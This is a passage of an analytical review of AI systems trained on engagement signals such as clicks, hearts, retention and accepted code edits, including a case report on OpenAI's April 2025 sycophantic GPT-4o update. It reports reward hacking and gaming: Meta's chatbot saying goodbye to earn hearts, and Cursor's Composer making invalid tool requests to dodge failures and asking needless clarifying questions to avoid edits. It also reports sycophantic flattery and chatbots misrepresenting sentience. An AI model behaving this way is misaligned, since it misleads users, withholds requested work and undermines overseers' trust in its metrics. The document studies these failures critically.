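In the more independent human comparison, annotators saw 300 pairs of advertisements, one from RELATE and one from the fine-tuned model, without knowing which was which. Judging meaning and naturalness, they preferred RELATE's text in 49% of pairs and the fine-tuned model's in 9%, and found no difference in 42%. This is good evidence that training for conversions need not make advertisements read worse if a judge also rewards quality. The comparison did not track what customers bought.

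The evidence on diversity is weaker. The researchers measured it with the same phrase-counting reward they used in training, which gave RELATE 0.82 and the fine-tuned model 0.72. A generator can score well on that measure by rewording the same sales pitch. Two of the three RELATE titles that the researchers published, for example, appeal to science, one for weight loss and one for hair loss. Three titles are too few to establish a pattern, but counting phrases would not detect this kind of repetition.

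### Checking claims against the advertiser's page

Another team at Baidu measured accuracy more directly. *Interactor* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes the longer descriptions under search advertisements. One AI judge checks whether a description contains knowledge useful for the search. A second checks that its claims agree with the landing page, the page that opens after a click. Each judge gives a pass or fail and explains its decision, and the generator can then revise the text. The reward adds these verdicts to a predicted click-through rate.

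The researchers compared the system with earlier methods they had adapted to the same task. For agreement with the landing page, Alibaba's method scored 0.634 out of 1, Baidu's own best single-pass production model scored 0.726, and the new system scored 0.872. If the score is the share of descriptions that passed, more than a quarter of the production model's descriptions contained at least one claim that the page didn't support.

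The improvement did not lower the predicted click-through rate, which was 12.4% for the new system and 12.3% for the production model. This is some evidence that accuracy can improve without reducing clicks, although Bing's phrase penalty did reduce them. The results may differ because Bing's generator could only drop a forbidden phrase, while Baidu's could replace an unsupported claim with something useful from the page or a web search.

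When the generator received only the judges' pass or fail verdicts, without their explanations, its agreement score dropped to 0.706, slightly below the single-pass model's. Kim's experiment with tables had found no benefit from detailed criticism, but Kim's generator had not been trained to use it.

Checking an advertisement against its landing page does not catch false claims that the page also makes. If the kettle shop's page falsely promises that the kettle will last 20 years, an advertisement that repeats the promise passes. The check also measures the same property that one of the judges rewards. Even so, it can reveal false claims that clicks and purchases would not.

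The system has been live since late May 2026 and serves more than 140,000 advertisers. Wei and colleagues update the click model every day with new user data, so clicks on generated descriptions can influence the scores of later ones. If Baidu also keeps training the generator, the system is closer to a continuous loop than AdLlama was.

### Using live tests to choose among many texts

A pipeline can also use clicks without retraining the generator. Lee and colleagues describe a Meta experiment in which the generator stayed the same. Meta tested 50 versions of a promotional email and measured how many recipients opened each one. The version that the ranking model placed first finished 43rd.

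The process began with ten human-written versions. A language model wrote five alternatives to a text, and the ranking model ordered them. The language model then used the ranking to critique the weaker texts and write five more. Meta repeated this many times, and people reviewed the leading texts before launch. The final test sent 40 AI versions and the ten human ones to 5.1 million recipients in three batches.

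The first batch gave every version an equal share of recipients. In later batches, each version's share matched the estimated probability that it was the best, so a version with a 40% chance would go to 40% of recipients. This method, called Thompson sampling, sends weak versions to fewer people than an even split does. In a simulation with 100,000 recipients and the open rates from the real test, the two methods were equally reliable at identifying a strong version, but Thompson sampling had about 65% less average loss relative to always sending the best version.

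The best AI version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human version. Two smaller tests, one with push notifications and one with another email, produced leads of 46.7% and 36.2%. Given how many people received each version, chance alone is unlikely to explain leads this large. But the AI had 40 entries against ten human ones, so it would usually produce the winner even if both groups were equally good. The six most successful emails were all AI versions, which would happen about 24% of the time if authorship made no difference.

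The results are therefore stronger evidence that testing many texts helps than that AI writes better than people. This may still be enough reason for a company to use AI, because people would take much longer to write 40 good alternatives.

It is also unclear how much the ranking model contributed. Its top 30 included five of the six versions that beat the best human one, but a random 30 would include 3.6 of the six on average, and at least five about 22% of the time. The winning version ranked 19th, and none of the six was in the top ten. The model had already helped select the texts for the test, so it may have been more useful for removing bad candidates earlier than for ranking those that remained.

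A separate experiment supports using the ranking model only lightly. Lee and colleagues scored revised texts with a second model trained on different A/B tests. On that model, the texts scored 0.355 points higher than the original AI texts after one round of revision, 0.221 higher after two, and 0.160 higher after three. Scores from the model that guided the revisions peaked after the second round. Overoptimization can evidently occur within two rounds even when nobody retrains the generator.

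### What happens after the click

The AdLlama test measured clicks, the email test measured opened messages, and the RELATE test measured purchases or other target actions. None of the three measured whether an advertisement's claims matched what customers later received, whether customers regretted their decisions, or whether they trusted advertisements less afterwards.

Conversions are a partial check on clicks. If a misleading advertisement attracts people who leave as soon as they see the product, clicks should rise while the share of clicks that lead to a purchase falls. Bu and colleagues report that the conversion rate of ByteDance's video system rose by 2.63% along with its click-through rate, so the extra clicks probably did not come only from curiosity. Meta's researchers left conversions out of both of their experiments because conversions are rarer, noisier or slower to arrive.

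Counting conversions can still reward a false claim if the customer only discovers it is false after converting. The published RELATE examples all concern health, where this risk is especially serious. One urges parents to act during a "critical window" for correcting a child's short-sightedness. If a worried parent books an appointment, the system may count a conversion whether or not the child needed treatment. Another recommends eating 1,200 to 1,500 calories a day without mentioning the reader's size or health. Companies could look for regret in refunds, returns, complaints and follow-up surveys, but these take weeks to collect, and by then a generator that trains on current conversions will already have changed.

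The way companies design the tests makes loss of trust harder to detect. In the AdLlama experiment, Meta assigned advertisers to the two groups, but the same Facebook user could see advertisements from both. If exaggerated text made people more suspicious of all advertising, clicks would fall in both groups and the comparison would miss much of the harm. To measure that harm, Meta would have to assign users instead, show each person only one kind of advertisement for months, and then compare how the two groups respond to the same new advertisement.

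## Field experiments with chatbots trained on user behaviour

Chatbot companies can record whether a user replies, reacts, asks for a different answer or returns the next day. Several have used these records to train chatbots or to choose between versions. Users mostly did more of whatever the companies trained or selected the chatbots to encourage. In the best-documented case, at Meta, the chatbot also became less helpful by Meta's own measure.

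### Conversation length and retention at Chai

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to AI characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wanted to make the characters more engaging without paying people to rank replies, so they used users' behaviour to label the replies. One kind of label marked a reply as good if the user kept talking after it, and another marked a reply as bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one.

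A small language model learned to predict these labels. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score. The chatbot itself stayed the same, although Irvine and colleagues planned to retrain it on new conversations.

They tested three of these reward models on new users for 30 days. For each one, the table compares the same chatbot with and without the reward model.

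| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Share of replies users asked to replace | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Retention improved least with the model that lengthened conversations most. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points each, so chance may explain part of the difference. Another plausible explanation is that while some people keep writing because they are enjoying themselves, others do so because the last reply confused them or left something unresolved, which gives them little reason to come back a month later.

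The length figures also leave out the heaviest use. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500. A few very long conversations can dominate an average, so the researchers counted only conversations with up to 100 messages. This made the comparison more stable, but the average would not show an increase in very long conversations.

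Irvine and colleagues reported only measures of engagement. They did not measure whether users felt better or worse, whether the chatbot told them anything false or harmful, or whether they saw less of other people. Later research suggests that these omissions matter. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These messages may not have caused the extra length, since users who are already absorbed may invite them. But a reward model learns from correlations, so if the same pattern held in its training data, it would score such messages highly either way.

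The evidence on users' well-being is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to lower well-being, but unhappy people may also be more likely to seek them out. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games each day. Afterwards, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group said they had carried on, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group. A companion chatbot evidently needn't be habit-forming, but a comparison with word games doesn't isolate the effect of training a chatbot for engagement.

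### Heart reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues changed the generator itself, using heart reactions from users of the Meta AI chatbot. They chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention, defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after the first day. Users who hearted a share of replies 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of retention. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up reactions and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down reactions. The researchers adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who give hearts may differ from others in many other ways.

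Han and colleagues trained the reward model on a million messages. Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart, so they raised the share of hearted messages in the training data to 10%. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate at which live users hearted messages. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so they expected it to improve only tone or style.

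They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Training for each version gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, with both rewards based on annotators' preferences. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

| | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
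| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. At the usual rate, a 28% increase means about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The published 95% intervals are about 1% to 19% for the smaller increase and 19% to 37% for the larger. Both intervals are probably too narrow because the calculation treats prompts as independent, even though one person can send many.

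The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Han and colleagues did not report whether the versions trained on hearts improved retention in the live test. Even if the link between hearts and retention seen among new users were causal, the 28% increase in hearts would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%, because hearts are rare.

### How the chatbot learned to say goodbye

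Users often give hearts as they leave, so a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to receive one as the average message in the training data. The reward model therefore scored farewells highly, and training made the chatbot produce more of them.

In one example, a user greets the chatbot and it answers that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, the version with the highest heart weight repeatedly says goodbye to a user typing gibberish. These farewells show overoptimization, since they were associated with hearts in old conversations but were no use to someone who had just arrived. Both heart-trained versions also ended replies with follow-up questions about half as often as the baseline.

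Farewells can explain only a small part of the 28% gain. The share of replies containing "bye" rose by 2.1 percentage points, and if those replies received hearts at twice the usual rate, they would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone. The heart-trained versions used more positive language and more exclamation marks, while average reply length hardly changed.

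Chai's labels would have discouraged this habit, because they rewarded keeping people talking and so counted a reply that ended the conversation as a failure. Training on those labels can lead a chatbot to prolong a conversation that should end, whereas training on the other company's labels can lead it to end one that has barely started.

### The cost in helpfulness

In their introduction, Han and colleagues describe an increase in hearts of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", and they make a similar claim in the conclusion. In the abstract, they are more careful and warn of reward hacking. In their results, the lower heart weight increased hearts by 9.7% and reduced helpfulness by about 4%, while the higher weight increased hearts by 28% and reduced helpfulness by about 16%. The claim is reasonable for the lower weight, but the higher weight clearly reduced helpfulness.

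The percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a better idea of the size of the loss. A reply that scores 0.07 points lower than another should win about 48% of comparisons, and one that scores 0.25 points lower should win about 44%. The more heavily trained version was moderately less helpful, at least according to a model trained on annotators' comparisons.

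The training method may have contributed to the unhelpful farewells. Each reward applied to its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model did not score the replies that were being trained to earn hearts. Only the KL penalty discouraged an unhelpful farewell. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness. That would reward a goodbye when the user is leaving but not in answer to a greeting.

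### Whether annotators represent users

Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators follow researchers' guidelines and so can't stand in for users, who have many different goals. Their experiment supports a narrow version of this argument. Adding hearts to the reward increased the number of hearts users gave, so the annotator-based rewards had missed something that prompts users to give them. But the experiment doesn't show that users preferred the new chatbot overall, because the researchers didn't ask them.

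Hearts may not represent users well either. A person who wants help with a spreadsheet may never give one, however good the answer is. When the chatbot answers a greeting with a farewell, an annotator's low rating probably reflects what the user wants better than the heart model's score does.

A second Meta project provides a better test of whether annotators can predict users' behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared how engaging replies were. In week-long live tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on the baseline in both breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the chatbots, and depth, the amount of use among those who used them. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and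 19.4% in depth, though new features such as image generation contributed to some of the improvements.

Annotators can therefore predict engagement well enough to increase it. But Meta had asked them about engagement, so their choices don't necessarily reflect what users would want on reflection. The annotators also disagreed with one another. A reward model trained on their choices matched about 71% of the verdicts on which three annotators agreed, but only about 60% of those made by single annotators.

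Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict reactions and whether a user would continue, and concluded that these were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning. They gave several reasons:

- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and farewells are common.
- They often skip the thumbs-up after a useful clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model favours long answers over questions.
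- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a model can score the activity instead of the reply.
- The model may give a reply credit for satisfaction that the user had already expressed earlier in the conversation.

The team used predictions of continued conversation and thumbs-up reactions only as extra scores when choosing training examples, which gave these behavioural signals less influence than in the heart experiment.

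Meta's annotator-based reward could also be overoptimized. Reward models based on user conversations scored the twelfth version's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but those based on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement breadth was almost unchanged and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply. The team then set a 65% limit on how often its reward models should score a new version above the old one, and treated anything higher as a warning.

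In a separate experiment, emojis were removed before the reward model scored the replies, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so the researchers had to clean the training prompts too.

### Choosing chatbots by whether users return

A company can also use retention to select a chatbot's instructions without retraining the model. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. AI agents look for patterns in what went wrong in conversations and write up to three new system prompts, the standing instructions that guide every conversation. After clinicians review these prompts, the system randomly assigns users the current prompt or a new one for about 48 hours. The new prompt with the largest gain in next-day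 retention becomes the standard if it passes automated checks for safety and sycophancy.

Over eight rounds, the measured gains compounded to 29.4%. That figure is too high because choosing the best of several noisy results favours lucky ones. If three new prompts were no better than the old one, but chance typically moved each result by 2 percentage points, the best of the three would still appear about 1.7 points better on average. After correcting for this effect, Zhu and colleagues estimated a total gain of 13.2%.

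Only two of the eight rounds gave convincing results on their own. The company kept no group of users on the original prompt because its policy forbids leaving people on a version it strongly believes is worse. The total therefore comes from chaining short comparisons rather than directly testing the first prompt against the last.

Zhu and colleagues defend retention as a proxy by pointing out that people who use Ash more also tend to improve more in their depression symptoms. But people who are improving may be more willing to keep using the chatbot, and the link could weaken once the company selects prompts for retention. A user who no longer needs help may also have no reason to return. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that symptom change is closer to what they care about, but say it takes too long to measure for each new prompt. The clinicians' review helps guard against bad instructions,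 but it happens before anyone knows how those instructions will affect particular conversations.

Predicting retention is difficult too. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) describe a Meta model that estimates whether a user will start another session within six hours. They compared its scores with 113 results from eight live tests of a chatbot. The model made 72 confident predictions about which version would get more engagement. Of these, 24 were right, 31 were wrong, and 17 were about differences that the live tests could not clearly detect.

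All 31 reversals came from comparisons between chatbots of different capability levels. When the researchers combined the score with other information, including which chatbot was more capable, none of the predictions were in the wrong direction. They had settled on this method before the eight tests ran, which makes the result more credible than a correction fitted afterwards. Meta uses the combined score to choose which versions and system prompts to test live, and Li and colleagues do not use it as a training reward. A generator trained on the uncorrected score could have learned to reduce engagement.

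### Coding assistants and accepted edits

Programmers can test what an assistant gives them, so their behaviour may be a better guide to quality. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a tool in the Cursor code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

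0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The tool therefore gains from a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and the benefit was fewer interruptions. If programmers had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, for example, the number they rejected would have fallen from 75 to about 54.

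A higher acceptance rate can thus come from suggesting less. *The road to better completions* by GitHub also reports how much suggested text programmers accept and keep, which a tool can't increase by withholding suggestions. For a new version of GitHub's Copilot assistant, that amount rose by 20% and the acceptance rate rose by 12%.

Cursor also retrains Composer, an AI agent that edits code on request, on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that a new version can go live every five hours if it passes automated tests. Taobao trains its homepage search suggestions less often. *AIGQ* (2026) reports that daily training on clicks raised the suggestions' click-through rate in a ten-day test.

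In Composer's live test, the measure of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company gave no confidence intervals. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain part of the improvement. At Chai, adding a one-second delay had shortened conversations by 3%.

Composer also learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid tool requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained an invalid request, such as a faulty command to read a file, so these failures did not count. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

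The second problem was harder to spot because it resembled good behaviour. Composer could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, Composer would have made far fewer edits. Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions asked too few questions, so the number of questions alone is a poor measure of quality.

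Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating easier to catch because real users want their work done. They add that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it must improve the model. That is correct, but both of Composer's tricks worked because the reward did not capture what users wanted. Users' responses helped only after engineers had recognized the problem and corrected the scoring.

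An edit that remains in the code is still better evidence of quality than a heart, because the programmer has usually had a chance to run it and tends to correct or complain about obvious failures. The measure is less reliable for faults that appear later, such as security holes or code that is hard to maintain. Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour, so an edit can be rewarded long before anyone discovers them.

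## A case report on the April 2025 ChatGPT update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT because it did well on the company's metrics, although some staff thought something was wrong with it. OpenAI withdrew the version within days because it was too sycophantic. The company published a detailed explanation on May 2, and newspapers later reported how much it had relied on measures of engagement.

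### How OpenAI trained the update

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. For such updates, OpenAI first trained the model on ideal replies written by people or by existing models. It then used reinforcement learning, with reward signals for whether replies were correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. People chose the signals and their weights, but OpenAI did not say how much of the scoring came from human raters and how much from AI judges.

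The April update combined several changes, including changes to how feedback, memory and newer data were used. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not say what that signal was.

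A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had described thumbs ratings as a regular part of its training and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The two explanations are compatible if the company had previously used the ratings differently, such as to choose training examples, but neither makes clear exactly what was new.

Changes that pass tests separately can fail together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the thumbs signal scores a flattering reply 1.5 points above a candid one, while the primary signal scores it 1 point below. A second change, perhaps to the training data, then halves the primary signal's penalty for flattery.

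| Weight on thumbs / primary signal | Primary signal's penalty for flattery | Flattering reply's total, relative to the candid one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 1 | −1.00 |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 0 / 1 | 0.5 | −0.50 |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.10 |

With either change alone, training still favours the candid reply. With both, it favours flattery.

### Good test results and uneasy testers

The update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before users see it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec already said the assistant should not "flatter [users] or agree with them all the time", as Fortune pointed out during the rollback. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users.

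The small number of people who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. But the metrics included side-by-side preferences, usage patterns and the same kind of thumbs ratings that had helped train the model, so flattery that users rewarded during training would probably do well in the test too.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company considered withholding it because of this, but launched it because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Human testers had noticed a problem, but the people who decided to launch gave their judgment less weight than the metrics.

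*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a more specific warning. Engineers had made many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. Four employees said users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users too much. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

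OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. That statement and the reporting could both be accurate if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. But if the reporting is right, some staff had identified the fault before the launch, which makes the decision to launch harder to defend than if they had only had a vague feeling that something was wrong.

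The return rates also suggest that engagement could have favoured flattery even if training had not used thumbs ratings, because picking the version that brought the most people back would have favoured any flattery that made them return.

The company's decision to overrule the testers is easier to understand from its position at the time. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that developers check hundreds of signals before a release, and observes that models often feel odd in ways that are hard to identify. Engineers who improve models by raising scores will naturally trust a good score more than a colleague's unease.

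### The rollback and the version it restored

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT's extravagant praise. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

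The backlash exposed a fault that the A/B test had missed. A compliment may be pleasant once and irritating the tenth time, or seem absurd only when somebody else reads it. The backlash doesn't prove, however, that most users disliked the update.

OpenAI called the restored version's replies "more balanced", but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version, released in late March and known as GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering and annoying. The company reportedly didn't want to restore an earlier version because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding.

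The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but the April update can't have caused all of them, because it was available for only a few days. Some involved long relationships with other versions, and we can't tell from a list of cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

An ordinary A/B test could easily miss such cases. After releasing a later model, GPT-5, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, and their experiences would barely affect the average. Experiments with simulated users had already shown that a chatbot can learn to treat a small, susceptible minority differently.

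### Whether approval itself was the fault

The episode can be read as evidence that training for users' approval leads to sycophancy. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is predictable when training rewards the reply a person likes at that moment. An unwelcome answer may prove useful only weeks later, for example when someone avoids a bad decision, and by then it is too late to reward the reply. They cite OpenAI's rollback as a sign that the problem is not rare.

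Reporting on earlier versions of GPT-4o supports this reading. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), says that an internal shift towards one-click feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and raised the number of daily users. It reports, citing people involved in the training, that GPT-4o learned from users' choices between two replies, and that ChatGPT showed users millions of these comparisons a day. Prerelease versions trained heavily on such choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

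If this is right, users' approval had shaped GPT-4o before OpenAI added the thumbs reward in April. That would help explain why the restored version was sycophantic too.

On the other reading, approval is a useful signal, but OpenAI gave it too much weight. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A model trained without any user feedback could repeat faults that its developers never notice. Lambert thinks the reward model for thumbs ratings was probably too easy to overoptimize, and that OpenAI had made its training more complex faster than it had improved its tests. He calls the result a training and evaluation error and rejects the idea that OpenAI intended it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

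Lambert also wrote that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies were not thinking about retention. That may have been true, but the later reporting suggests that retention influenced which version OpenAI released. A product team can select the version that keeps people online even if the engineers who trained it had no interest in doing so.

Replacing users with paid annotators might not remove the problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models of human preferences often favoured well-written sycophantic replies over more accurate ones. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. Having somebody else judge the reply might therefore help, although that person may not know what the user needed.

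Some sycophancy also appears before preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models from different stages of training. Every base model, which had only learned to predict text, tended to defer to claims in the prompt. The tendency to abandon a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every version that had received further training.

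*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that validation of users rose sharply in every model family during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which models imitate example replies. This finding weakens the claim that approval is the only source of sycophancy. It explains less about the April update, because it concerns how sycophancy first develops, whereas OpenAI's model had already been through this stage when its sycophancy suddenly increased.

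The most plausible explanation combines the two readings. Users' approval favoured agreeable replies, and the balance of the other rewards determined whether those replies won. In the invented example, either removing the thumbs signal or restoring the full penalty for flattery would make the candid reply win again, so neither the signal nor the weakened penalty is the sole cause. The two readings still imply different remedies. If the only problem is that approval is overweighted, there should be some weight at which it improves the model without making it more sycophantic, and Meta's experiment with heart reactions suggests that a smaller weight does less damage.

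OpenAI did not publish the evidence needed to find such a weight for GPT-4o. It reported no ablation, in which developers retrain the model without one change to see what difference that change made. Testing every combination of the three changes it named would have required eight versions of the model, and the update included other changes too. OpenAI also left out the reward weights, the size of the A/B test and any measurement of sycophancy before and after the update. Its explanation of the cause is therefore an informed opinion from people who had the best access to the data but also had a reputation to protect.

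The evidence about the release process is stronger, because OpenAI admitted that the model passed its quantitative tests and that the company overruled its testers. But one case can't show how often testers' doubts are justified. If testers also felt uneasy about many updates that turned out well, a rule that let them block any launch they doubted would block those updates too.

### New release rules and continuing pressure for engagement

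After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, and to act on qualitative signs even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight in decisions, consider an extra trial phase with volunteers, and explain even small updates to users.

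Outsiders can check the last promise most easily. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists safety documents for incremental updates, including two from October 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes mental health tests in which simulated users try to provoke bad replies. For an August 2026 update, OpenAI ran its safety tests, including those on mental health, at the models' lowest reasoning settings, because most people use ChatGPT that way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also provides for alignment tests when the company deploys a model internally. These measures make OpenAI more likely to detect a fault, but it's unclear from them what the company would do if users liked a model and its testers didn't.

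GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, validated users less and challenged delusional ideas more. Stanford psychiatrists who tested both models with the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it cold and protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) said these users had needed more time to move their work to other models. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, citing declining use. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but also cites Wall Street Journal reporting that officials had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

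OpenAI continued to pursue engagement. In October 2025, according to four employees who spoke to the New York Times, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that included a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. A spokesperson said that OpenAI looks at whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful to them. That is a reasonable argument, but people can also return because they have become dependent. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though heavy use may not have been the cause.

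In December 2025, Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to Schechner and colleagues, he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals and could now benefit from them. That could be true if the new tests work and people who can stop a launch take them seriously.

A legal investigation may produce more evidence about these decisions. In June 2026, a group of American state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including user engagement and retention, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). Tom's Hardware (2026) describes the subpoena as a step to gather information, not a formal accusation.

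## Audits and surveys that compare clicks with what users want

Social media companies have long treated clicks and viewing time as signs that people value what they see, much as OpenAI has treated users' return visits. Their recommender systems choose and order the posts or videos each user sees, mostly favouring those the user is likely to click on, watch or share. Researchers and some companies have checked the assumption by asking users about individual items. Engagement seems to be a fair guide to the subjects people like but a poor guide to the political posts they want to see. These studies covered ordinary feeds, so they apply only indirectly to pipelines that generate their own content.

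### Impulsive and reflective preferences

A platform that tries only to make its users happy can still make them worse off if it judges their happiness by their behaviour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

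In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences are the ones that count. After each item, the impulsive side wants another with probability p, and the user then carries on without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides. Its interest survives each item with probability q, and once the interest has gone, further items are worth nothing. An item seen before then is worth v on average. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever the user could have been doing instead. The averages for a visit are

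items seen = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit the user wants, and the second covers the part impulse adds. Users know the average value of a visit and stay away if it is negative. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
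| More interesting | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| More compulsive | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Very compulsive | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly more compulsive still | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that counts items would record the same improvement, from 10 to 14 items, whether it had made the feed more interesting or more compulsive. If it kept making the feed more compulsive, engagement would keep rising until the user suddenly quit. Return visits would give little warning, because the user keeps coming back as long as a visit is worth anything.

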